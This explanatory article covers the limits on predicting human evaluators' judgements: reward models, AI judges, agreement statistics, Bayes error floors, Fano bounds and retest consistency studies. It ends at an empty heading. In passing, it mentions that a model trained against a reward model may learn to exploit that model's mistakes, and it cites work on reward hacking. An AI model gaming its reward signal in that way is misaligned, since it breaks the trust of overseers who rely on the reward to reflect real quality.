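# How accurately can a model predict human evaluators' judgements? Error floors, label noise and changing standards

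## What does it mean to predict an evaluator's judgement?

Developers of AI systems use human judgements to train and test their models, but collecting those judgements is slow and expensive. Developers therefore also build models that predict what a person would judge, and use the predictions instead. Both the model and the people limit how accurate these predictions can be, because people disagree with one another, contradict their earlier verdicts and change their standards. If two people give opposite verdicts on the same thing, for example, a single prediction can match at most one of them.

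*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and recent sources are worth checking. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. A reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to score answers) receives the question and both answers, and has to predict which one the user preferred.

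The question and its two answers together form the item, x. The person who judges it is the evaluator, also called a rater, annotator or labeler. The evaluator's recorded choice is the label, y, which is 1 for the Ramaphosa answer and 0 for the Zuma answer. Each label records one evaluator's judgement of one item on one occasion, and a colleague, or the same evaluator a month later, might choose differently. The label probability, η(x) (eta), is the probability that an evaluator drawn at random from a stated pool gives x the label 1. Zuma left office in 2018, so η(x) for this item is presumably close to 1, though the caveat may lead a few evaluators to choose the Zuma answer. For two competent poems about autumn, η(x) could be close to one half.

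η(x) has to be estimated, because datasets hold only a few labels per item, often just one. When several evaluators have judged the same item, the share who chose label 1 is an estimate of η(x), called a soft label.

### How reward models and AI judges work

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt p and an answer a, that number is the reward r(p, a). A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

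$$P(b \text{ preferred to } a) = \sigma\big(r(p,b) - r(p,a)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 0.73, and a lead of three points gives it 0.95. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The output is therefore an estimate of η(x), and the predicted label for any single comparison is the answer with the higher reward. Liu and colleagues point out that only the differences between rewards matter, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

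The developer then uses the reward model to train another model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Forty contractors ranked model outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts that no contractor had labelled. The reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the model may otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

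An AI judge does a similar job with a simpler setup. Someone writes instructions (which answer is more helpful? is this response biased?), appends the item, and asks a general-purpose language model for the verdict a human evaluator would give. The model may never have been given a label from the evaluators it replaces. Researchers mostly use AI judges to evaluate other models, because collecting human verdicts on thousands of outputs would take too long. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), for instance, examines how typos and informal spelling affect four AI judges' assessments of whether responses are biased. AI judges can also supply the comparisons used in training, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

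### Error, agreement and chance

The error rate of a predictor is the share of items on which its guess differs from the label it is meant to predict. For two evaluators the corresponding quantity is the agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same label. Both are easy to read and both can flatter. Suppose two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, each check the same 100 answers for harmful content:

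| | Omar: acceptable | Omar: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: acceptable | 85 | 5 |
| Ruth: harmful | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. But each of them calls 90 answers acceptable, so they would agree often even if they ignored the text and handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement P_o with this chance agreement P_e:

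$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If Ruth and Omar had each called half of the answers harmful and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Chance agreement is also usually about 50% when evaluators compare two answers, because researchers can shuffle which answer comes first. If evaluators choose each position equally often, kappa is 2P_o − 1, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

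We can also compute kappa for a predictor by treating it as another evaluator. A program that called every answer acceptable would agree with Ruth 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that kappa's correction for chance can make it low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates. Kappas from datasets with different proportions of harmful answers are therefore hard to compare. The guide also covers related measures for other study designs. One is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of evaluators and with missing labels, and is common in studies of subjective judgement.

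### Four things a prediction can be about

"Predicting human judgement" can refer to at least four different targets, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another. Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900. One answer gives 28 in a single curt line. The other gives 29 and explains, in a friendly paragraph, that every fourth year is a leap year. The correct answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Label 1 means preferring the answer "29", which 70% of the evaluators in the pool would choose, so η(x) = 0.7. On a panel of three, Ruth chooses "28", while Omar and Lena choose "29". A reward model predicts label 1.

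| Target | Its value for this item | The prediction "1" is |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict of a randomly drawn evaluator | 1 with probability 0.7 | right 70% of the time |
| Verdict of a named evaluator, Ruth | 0 | wrong |
| Majority verdict of the panel | 1 | right |
| Correct answer | 0 | wrong |

The model is the same in every row. Anyone who reports its accuracy has to say which row they mean, and the choice affects how hard the task is.

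A panel's majority verdict and a random evaluator's verdict have different probabilities, even when both come from the same pool. A random evaluator from this pool chooses "29" with probability 0.7, but a fresh panel of three would return label 1 with probability 0.784 (all three choose "29" with probability 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 0.441). A larger panel would return it even more reliably. A panel may also have no majority. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an item in which four evaluators had to decide whether "I agree with what you said" follows from "yeah i can believe that". Two thought that it follows, and two thought that it neither follows nor contradicts. The paper describes a competition for systems that predict disagreement, with two separate tasks on such items. In one, the system predicts how the labels divide,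 here half and half. In the other, it receives an evaluator's identity and predicts that person's label, so it needs different outputs for evaluators who disagreed.

A model can be asked to predict the correct answer only for items that have one. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two models of labelling. In one, each item j has a single true label μ_j, and any departure from it is error. In the other, each evaluator i has their own true label, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how they read the item. The paper's example is the remark "You're being ridiculous", which one person labels offensive on two occasions and another labels inoffensive on both. If the question is what each of them finds offensive, neither has made a mistake. Other questions, such as how many days there were in February 1900, have one correct answer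 for everyone. Much of what evaluators judge in practice, such as whether an answer is helpful or whether one summary is better than another, lies between these two cases.

The pool of evaluators also needs to be stated, because η(x) for 40 contractors is a different quantity from η(x) for the public. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

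### Why verdicts depart from the target

Four things can make a recorded label differ from what a predictor is meant to predict, and the February item can illustrate each of them.

Ruth knows the leap-year rule and means to choose "28", but she is tired and clicks the wrong answer. This is a slip. On another day she would label the item differently, and you can't tell from the item's text which day it was.

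Omar likes friendly, detailed answers and consistently chooses them. This preference is a stable difference between him and other evaluators. Its effect on his judgements looks like noise if a model's input includes only the item, but is quite predictable if the input also identifies him as the evaluator.

Most evaluators in the pool believe that every fourth year is a leap year. This systematic error pushes the labels in the same wrong direction on every item about a century year not divisible by 400, such as 1800 or 1900. A model can learn the error as easily as it can learn a true rule.

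Then the company rewrites its guidelines and tells evaluators to check the facts before they consider tone. η(x) falls from 0.7 to, say, 0.2 for the same item. This is drift, a change over time in the verdict that the same item would receive. Events in the world can also cause drift. In 2017, when Zuma was still in office, evaluators would presumably have preferred the Zuma answer in the PRISM item.

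Chew and colleagues write most of this as a sum. The error in the label that evaluator i gives to item j on trial t is

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where σ_ijt stands for momentary lapses, ρ_i for the evaluator's lasting tendencies and β_j for the difficulty of the item. One of their examples of a lapse is a person who correctly accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and rejects it on another trial. For ρ_i they imagine two people who differ every time over vitamin D and bone fractures because only one of them has medical training. The term β_j covers two situations that matter differently for prediction. A difficult item may scatter the labels, which moves η(x) towards one half and makes any single label hard to guess. Or it may mislead nearly everyone in the same way, which moves η(x) towards the wrong extreme and makes the label easy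 to guess and false. The sum has no term for drift.

Psychologists make similar distinctions under other names. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview about judgement in organisations, Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error and noise as the variability of error. His co-author Olivier Sibony separates "level noise", where some raters are more generous than others, from "occasion noise", where the same rater is in a better mood on one day than on another. Sibony also says that an algorithm removes noise because it gives the same judgement every time, but he worries that it may carry over a bias from the human judgements behind it. A reward model trained on the February labels would carry over their bias by choosing "29" every time.

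It is impossible to tell from a single label which of the four applies. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers one way to separate slips from stable differences. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote reasons for their labels, and about two months later they judged whether each pair of label and reason, including their own, was valid. A label looks like a slip if the annotator who gave it rejects it on review, and like a real difference of view if she stands by it when her colleagues disagree. This test is not conclusive, because an annotator's standard can change in two months. Looking at many items helps, because slips should fall in both directions, while drift would tend to shift the labels of similar items the same way.

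### The standard learning setting

Learning theory offers guarantees of roughly this form: given enough examples, a learning algorithm will, with high probability, return a predictor whose error on new items is close to the lowest error available within the class of predictors it searches. The best-known version is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The guarantees rest on assumptions about where the examples come from:

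- Each training example (x, y) is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution.
- The labels come from one fixed source. In the simplest version this is a rule h, with y = h(x) for every item. In a more general version it is a probability, so that y = 1 with probability η(x).
- The new items and labels on which the predictor is tested come from the same distribution.

If evaluators sometimes slip, the same item can receive both labels, so a fixed rule no longer describes their judgements. The more general version still holds if slips occur independently and at a steady rate, because η(x) can include the chance of a slip. But slips cause some error that no predictor can remove. The lowest error rate any predictor can achieve is called the Bayes error, or error floor.

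Stable differences between evaluators also break the fixed rule. η(x) accounts for them too if a new evaluator is drawn at random for each item, but real projects rarely do this. If the 40 InstructGPT contractors had split the 33,000 comparison prompts evenly, each would have handled more than 800. One contractor's labels all reflect the same tastes, so they are not independent draws from the pool, and 800 of them carry less information about η(x) in general than 800 labels from 800 people would. If the people who later use the model differ from the contractors, the test labels also come from a different distribution than the training labels.

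Evaluators' systematic errors violate none of these assumptions when the target is an evaluator's verdict, because the labels are samples of the verdicts being predicted. The guarantee then holds in full. If the target is instead the correct answer, the labels are samples of the wrong quantity, and adding more of them only brings the predictor closer to the evaluators' mistake.

Under drift, both the data distribution and the rule that labels the data can change over time. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) observes that standard models evaluate a learner on the same distribution that produced its training set, whereas some data, such as data on consumer preferences, come from a distribution that changes. Theorists account for changes in the labelling rule by indexing it by time. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) writes the rule as h_t and assumes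 that it stays close to h_(t−1), while *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) allows it to change on every round. A learner with m examples, labelled under h_1 to h_m, then has to predict under h_(m+1), which may differ from all the earlier rules.

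## What is the lowest error any predictor could reach?

Even if standards don't change and a predictor has the exact value of η(x) for every item, it will get some verdicts wrong, because it must predict a single label for items that evaluators label both ways. Its error rate depends only on how the values of η(x) are distributed across items.

### The best guess for one item

In the February item, 70% of the evaluators would choose "29" (label 1). A guess of 1 has a 0.3 probability of disagreeing with a randomly drawn evaluator, and a guess of 0 has a 0.7 probability. Those are the only two guesses, so the lowest possible error on this item is 0.3.

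The same reasoning works for any η(x). Let h(x) be the label that a predictor guesses for item x. Its probability of error is

$$P(h(x) \neq y) = \begin{cases} 1-\eta(x) & \text{if } h(x)=1 \\ \eta(x) & \text{if } h(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

The better guess is 1 when η(x) is above one half and 0 when it is below. At exactly one half, either guess is wrong half the time. Statisticians call the rule that always guesses the more likely label the Bayes classifier, h*. Its error at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x).

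Guessing at random doesn't lower the error. A predictor that imitates the pool by guessing "29" 70% of the time is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Any mixture of the two guesses has an error between 0.3 and 0.7, so always guessing "29" gives the lowest error.

The error rate on a whole dataset is the average of these errors over its items. A predictor can choose its guess for each item separately, so a good guess on one item never forces a bad guess on another. The rule with the lowest error on every item therefore has the lowest average error too:

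$$L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}\big]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over items, weighted by how often they occur. The formula gives the Bayes error, or error floor. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces it to a 1968 paper by Cover. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) gives two practical reasons to know the floor. Looking for further improvement is pointless once a model has reached it, and a measured error below it may mean the model has overfitted the test set.

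### A worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of comparisons, evaluators nearly all agree on half of the items, lean one way on 30%, and split evenly on the other 20%.

| Items | Share of the dataset | η(x) | Lowest error, one random evaluator | Lowest error, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 0.95 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Leaning | 30% | 0.75 | 25% | 10.4% |
| Even | 20% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
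| All | 100% | | 20% | 13.2% |

For a single random evaluator, the floor is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the accuracy ceiling is 80%. Half of the floor comes from items on which evaluators split evenly, although these make up only a fifth of the dataset. If a reward model has 77% accuracy on this dataset, better learning could remove only 3 of its 23 percentage points of error.

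The last column changes the target. Suppose five evaluators, drawn independently from the pool, judge each item, and the predictor has to match their majority. On a leaning item, all five choose label 1 with probability 0.237, exactly four do with probability 0.396, and exactly three do with probability 0.264. The majority is therefore label 1 with probability 0.896, compared with 0.75 for one evaluator. On a clear item the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.999. On an even item it stays at 0.5, because a larger panel has no lean to amplify. The ceiling becomes

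$$0.5 \times 0.999 + 0.3 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.868$$

The best predictor makes the same guesses in both cases, but its accuracy rises from 80% against a single evaluator's labels to 86.8% against the panel's majority labels. The gain comes entirely from averaging out differences between panel members. As the panel grows, the ceiling approaches 90%. The remaining 10% is error on items that split evaluators evenly, where the majority label is a coin flip. Two papers that report accuracy on the same items can therefore differ by several points because only one of them used majority labels.

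### What a wrong guess costs

A real predictor will sometimes guess the less likely label. Its error on that item is then the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x) instead of the smaller, and the difference between the two is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over items gives the excess error, the part that better learning could remove:

$$L(h) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|2\eta(x)-1| \cdot \mathbf{1}(h(x) \neq h^*(x))\,\big]$$

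The term **1**(·) is 1 on items where the predictor's label differs from the Bayes classifier's and 0 elsewhere. Each difference raises the expected error by 0.90 on a clear item, 0.50 on a leaning item and nothing on an even one. The reward model with 77% accuracy might have chosen the less likely label on leaning items that make up 6% of the dataset (0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03), or on clear items that make up 3.3% of it (0.033 × 0.9 ≈ 0.03). Its accuracy would be the same in both cases, but the second is probably more worrying because the model would be getting items wrong on which nearly all evaluators agree.

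Choosing the less likely label on a near-even item adds little error, because the evaluators hardly favour either label. On 1,000 items with η(x) = 0.52, the Bayes classifier gets about 480 of the verdicts wrong, and a predictor that makes the opposite guess every time gets about 520 wrong. The better guess on such items is also very hard to learn, since it would take about 2,500 verdicts on a single item before a share of 0.52 stood two standard errors above one half.

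The formula also limits how much damage imprecise estimates can do. A reward model has only an estimate of η(x), written η̂(x), and guesses the label that the estimate favours. It departs from the Bayes classifier only if η̂(x) and η(x) lie on opposite sides of one half, in which case the distance between them is at least |η(x) − ½|. It follows that

$$L(h) - L^* \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)|\,\big]$$

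If the estimates are off by 0.02 on average, the excess error is at most 4 percentage points, and often much less. An estimate of 0.80 for a clear item is off by 0.15 but adds no excess error, because it still leads to the right label.

### More than two labels

With K possible labels, the best guess is again the most probable one. If p_k(x) is the probability that a random evaluator gives label k, the floor is

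$$L^* = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-\max_k p_k(x)\Big]$$

Jeong, Cardone and Dytso use this form in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (2023). They note that the lowest possible error ranges from 0, when the evaluators are unanimous on every item, to 1 − 1/K, when all K labels are equally likely on every item. With three labels, the upper limit is two thirds.

Adding an answer option can raise or lower the error floor. If evaluators can answer "about equal" as well as choose a side, some items that used to split 50–50 might get a clear majority for "about equal", which would lower the floor, while others might split three ways, which would raise it.

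### When the predictor reports a probability

Error rates only count whether the guess was right, but a reward model produces a probability, and its training uses it. The usual score is the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the label the evaluator actually chose. A model that puts 0.95 on the chosen label loses little, and one that puts 0.05 on it loses a lot. If the model reports probability q for label 1 on an item, its expected loss is

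$$-\eta\log q-(1-\eta)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(\eta) + D(\eta\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, H(η) = −η log η − (1−η) log(1−η), is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain a single verdict is. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and reported probabilities, which is never negative and is zero only when q = η. The lowest expected log loss is therefore the average entropy over items, or the conditional entropy H(Y|X).

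With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.286 bits for a clear item, 0.811 for a leaning item and 1 for an even item. The average for the example is

$$0.5 \times 0.286 + 0.3 \times 0.811 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.587 \text{ bits}$$

Machine learning software usually uses natural logarithms, so 0.587 bits becomes a loss of 0.407. A reward model whose loss on new comparisons has settled near 0.41 can learn little more from this dataset.

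A predictor can reach the lowest possible error rate while its log loss stays far above the minimum. For example, a model that picks the likelier label on every item but always gives it a probability of 0.51 would have an accuracy of 80%, the best possible. Its log loss would be 0.98 bits, close to the 1 bit of a model that reports 0.5 every time. Such a model would work for choosing between two answers, but it couldn't distinguish a close call from an obvious one.

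### Fano's inequality

Sometimes a researcher can estimate the entropy of the labels but wants to know the lowest error rate. An inequality that Robert Fano proved in the 1950s connects them. For any predictor with error rate e,

$$H(Y|X) \;\le\; H(e) + e\,\log_2(K-1)$$

To see why, suppose someone knows the predictor's guess and you want to tell them which label the evaluator chose. You first say whether the guess was right, which takes at most H(e) bits per item on average. If it was wrong, you also say which of the other K − 1 labels the evaluator chose, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together these messages identify the label, so they must use at least as many bits as the label's entropy, which means the error rate must be high when the entropy is high.

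With two labels, the last term disappears because log₂ 1 = 0. In the three-group example, H(e) must be at least 0.587, so e must be at least 14.1%. This bound is correct but lower than the actual floor of 20%.

Fano's bound is lower because it uses only the average entropy, and datasets with the same average can have different floors. If every item had η(x) = 0.859, the average entropy would also be 0.587 bits, and the floor would be exactly 14.1%. If the evaluators split evenly on 58.7% of the items and were unanimous on the rest, the average entropy would be the same, but the floor would be 29.3%. Fano's bound has to hold for all of these datasets, so it can't be higher than the lowest of their floors. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) shows that with two labels, each point on Fano's bound is attained by some distribution, so the average entropy alone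 can't give a better lower bound.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, points out that the looseness disappears if you apply the inequality to each two-label item separately, since H(e) ≥ H(η) then gives e ≥ min(η, 1 − η). With three or more labels, Fano's inequality can be loose even for a single item. If a large pool split evenly between two of the three possible labels, as the four evaluators did on the pair of sentences above, the entropy would be 1 bit and the lowest error would be 50%, but Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 22.7%. That bound is exact for a different item with the same entropy, where 77.3% of the pool choose one label and the rest split evenly between the other two.

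If the label probabilities have been estimated, 1 − max p is therefore the better floor to use for the error rate. Inoshita uses it and also reports the Fano bound, partly because entropy gives the floor for the log loss too.

### The floor for comparisons

In the Bradley–Terry model, η(x) depends only on the gap g between the rewards of the two answers. If evaluators really do choose this way, the best guess is the answer with the higher reward, and it is wrong with probability

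$$1-\sigma(|g|) = \frac{1}{1+e^{|g|}}$$

The error floor is 50% for a gap of 0, 26.9% for a gap of 1, 11.9% for a gap of 2 and 4.7% for a gap of 3. In the worked example, the clear items have a gap of about 2.9 and the leaning items have a gap of 1.1.

An experiment by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, shows how high this floor can be. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 answers from one small language model and arranged them in 300 pairs, for 300,000 comparisons in total. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels favoured the answer with the lower reward. A predictor that knew every reward exactly would therefore match only about 66.4% of these labels. The 33.6% error floor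 is about the same as if every pair had a reward gap of 0.7.

These labels are simulated, so the experiment shows what the standard formula implies for pairs of answers from the same model, but doesn't measure how noisy people's judgements are. A researcher who trained a reward model on this data and saw 65% accuracy might conclude that it had learned badly, even though 65% is close to the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on this data.

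The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. Aouad and colleagues divide the gap by a noise scale β before it enters the formula. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does the same but calls the scale temperature. In its example, doubling the temperature halves every gap, so a simulated labeller that got a pair right 90% of the time now gets it right only 75% of the time. The floor for that pair rises from 10% to 25%, although the answers are the same.

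Human comparisons follow the same pattern. In Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), evaluators recorded how much better they found the answer they chose. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure". Its overall accuracy was 63.2%, so the same model would have scored 17.5 points higher on a test set containing only the "significantly better" choices.

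These figures are one model's accuracies, so they reflect excess error as well as the floor. Meta found that accuracy was still rising as the training data grew. But Meta also found that evaluators agreed more often on pairs with distinct answers, which suggests that the floor is lower for those pairs.

An accuracy ceiling therefore doesn't carry over from one dataset to another, even if the same people judge both under the same instructions. Swapping the shares of clear and even items in the worked example, so that 20% are clear and 50% are even, raises the floor from 20% to 33.5% and lowers the ceiling from 80% to 66.5%. A model with 70% accuracy on the first dataset and 66% on the second is 10 points below the ceiling on the first but only half a point below it on the second, so it is closer to the ceiling on the dataset where its raw accuracy is lower.

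### Preferences that no reward model can fit

The error floor applies to every possible predictor, including ones that a reward model can't imitate. A reward model gives each answer one number, so it must rank the answers to a prompt. The majority preferences of a pool of evaluators may not form a ranking. Suppose a third of the evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

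If the three pairs are equally common, the lowest possible error is 33.3%. A reward model that scores each answer separately has an error of at least 44.4%, because its scores rank the answers and any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. More data won't remove this extra error, but a predictor that compares both answers directly could.

The best ranking also depends on how often each pair occurs. If A and C are rarely compared, the ranking with the lowest error is A above B above C, which gets that rare pair wrong. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution the answers come from.

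### What the floor is relative to

Since η(x) is a probability given x, the floor depends on what x contains. Suppose half of the items ask how many days February 1900 had and half ask the same about February 1901, always with the answers "28" and "29". The evaluators choose "29" with probability 0.7 for 1900 and 0.05 for 1901. A predictor that sees the question has a floor of (0.3 + 0.05)/2 = 17.5%. A predictor that sees only the two answers can't distinguish the years. The evaluators choose "29" on 37.5% of all items, so its best strategy is always predicting "28", which gives a floor of 37.5%.

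Extra information can never raise the floor, because a predictor can ignore it, but it doesn't always lower it. If 1901 is replaced with 1904, a leap year for which 98% choose "29", the best guess is "29" for both questions, and the error floor is 16% whether or not the predictor sees the question. Hiding the question still raises the log loss floor, from 0.51 to 0.63 bits, because the predictor can no longer tell the near-unanimous question from the contested one. Knowing who the evaluator is can lower the floor in the same way as knowing the question.

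Inoshita defines the label probabilities relative to the population of evaluators, the guidelines they follow, the context in which they see the item, and the labels they can choose from, so a change in any of these can also change the floor. When the company in the February example told evaluators to check facts first, η(x) fell from 0.7 to 0.2, and the floor for that item fell from 30% to 20%.

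Ushio and colleagues give an example from image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures. Its creators searched the internet for the name of each class and shrank the pictures they found, so the labels are roughly those that people would give to the full-size versions. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each of the shrunken test pictures. They were less certain because the pictures were harder to make out. Researchers estimated an error floor from the CIFAR-10H labels that was higher than the error a modern network had already achieved on CIFAR-10. This was possible because the network was tested against the original labels, which came from a different labelling process.

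The best prediction also depends on the loss function. The Bayes classifier guesses the more likely label because an error rate counts all mistakes equally. But if label 1 means "harmful", and passing a harmful answer is ten times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the best rule is to guess "harmful" whenever η(x) is above 1/11, or about 9%. On an item that 20% of evaluators would call harmful, this rule disagrees with 80% of them but has a lower expected loss than guessing "acceptable".

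### Verdicts and correct answers

The error floor limits how well a model can predict verdicts, but not how often it can be right about the facts. A calendar program always gives the correct number of days in February 1900, but it would predict only 30% of the evaluators' verdicts in the February example. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

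The Bayes classifier predicts 80% of the verdicts in the three-group example, but how often it gives the correct answer depends on where the evaluators make their mistakes. Suppose that every item has one correct answer. If most evaluators are right on each of the clear and leaning items, the classifier is right on all of those and on half of the even items, which makes 90% of the dataset. It is then right more often than a typical evaluator, because it follows the majority and so avoids individual mistakes. But if most evaluators share a misconception about the leaning items, the classifier gets all of those wrong and is correct on only 60% of the dataset.

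## How consistent are human evaluators?

The worked example used invented label probabilities. On a real dataset, the floor depends on how often evaluators contradict one another and themselves. Researchers measure the first with the agreement rate and the second with retest agreement, the share of items on which one evaluator gives the same label twice.

A label probability alone can't distinguish disagreement between evaluators from inconsistency within each evaluator. Suppose η(x) is 0.5 for some version of the February item. Half of the pool might always choose "28" and the other half "29", so two random evaluators would agree half the time but each would always repeat their own verdict. Or everyone might be guessing, so two verdicts from the same person would also match only half the time. Knowing who is judging would lower the 50% error floor only in the first case.

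### Agreement between evaluators

Early papers on training language models from human feedback reported agreement rates that people still use as reference points. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), contractors compared summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with the researchers on 77% (±2 points) of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73% (±4 points). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of the training labels, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

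Chance agreement on a comparison is about 50%, so these rates correspond to kappas between 0.26 and 0.55. OpenAI gave the summary contractors detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored their agreement with the researchers, while Anthropic largely left its crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. That difference may explain part of the gap, but the items differed too. Evaluators can check a summary against the original post, but they often have nothing to check an open-ended conversation against.

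Later figures fall in the same range. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators agreed with them about 64% of the time.

### The same choice a week or two later

Sifar and Srivastava (2021), in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, asked the same people the same questions again and ruled out settled differences in taste as the only cause of this disagreement. The questions came from a tournament for models of economic choice. Each offered a safe option and a risky option with the same expected value, along the lines of 20 tokens for certain or a 20% chance of 100 tokens.

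In the main experiment, 58 university students answered 30 problems a week online for three weeks. Half of the first week's problems reappeared in the second week and the other half in the third. The median Cohen's kappa between a student's first and second answers was 0.25 both after one week and after two. For a student who takes the risky option half the time, a kappa of 0.25 means repeating 62.5% of their choices, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

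The students were more consistent as a group than individually. The option that most students chose the first time was again the majority choice on 85% of the problems after one week and on 78% after two. The share of students who took the risky option correlated with the share in the first week at 0.78 after one week and 0.67 after two. As with the panel of five in the worked example, individual reversals partly cancel out when many people answer.

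But each of the 58 students repeated 15 of the 60 problems at a time, so only about 15 students repeated any given problem each week. If opinion on a problem is nearly even, the majority among 15 people can easily change by chance. The drop from 85% to 78% amounts to about four problems out of 60, which is too few to show that the extra week made a difference.

In a second experiment, 47 people learned the odds by drawing sample outcomes from each option until they felt ready to choose. They were more consistent, with median kappas of 0.40 after one week and 0.32 after two, and the majority choice stayed the same on 90% and 88% of problems, respectively. It's hard to tell why, because they experienced the payoffs instead of reading about them and also received money that depended on one of their choices, while the 58 students received none.

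I would expect comparisons of chatbot answers to be more repeatable than these gambles, at least on average.

 

The expected values matched, so a student who changed their choice lost nothing on average. Choosing between the gambles is therefore more like choosing between the two competent poems than like answering the question about the South African president.

### The same answers three days later

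*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest on real chatbot answers. Participants supplied facts about themselves and questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model answered each question twice, once with some of those facts and once without. The participants then rated each pair of answers on a five-point scale, from one answer being "much better" through "about the same" to the other being "much better".

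Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of these comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). This included 34 of the 46 cases where they had first rated one answer "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had rated it "slightly better" (58.6%).

The sample is too small to establish a difference between strong and weak preferences, though the difference is in the expected direction and fits Meta's finding that evaluators agree more often on pairs with distinct answers. A standard test gives a z-score of about 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and even that requires treating the 75 comparisons as independent when they come from only ten people. The 68% figure also slightly understates consistency, because someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as having failed to repeat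 their verdict. The published counts don't separate these small changes from full reversals.

The researchers responded to the retest by evaluating their models only on "much better" pairs. This probably gives them cleaner labels, but it also raises the accuracy ceiling.

### How much of the disagreement is within one person?

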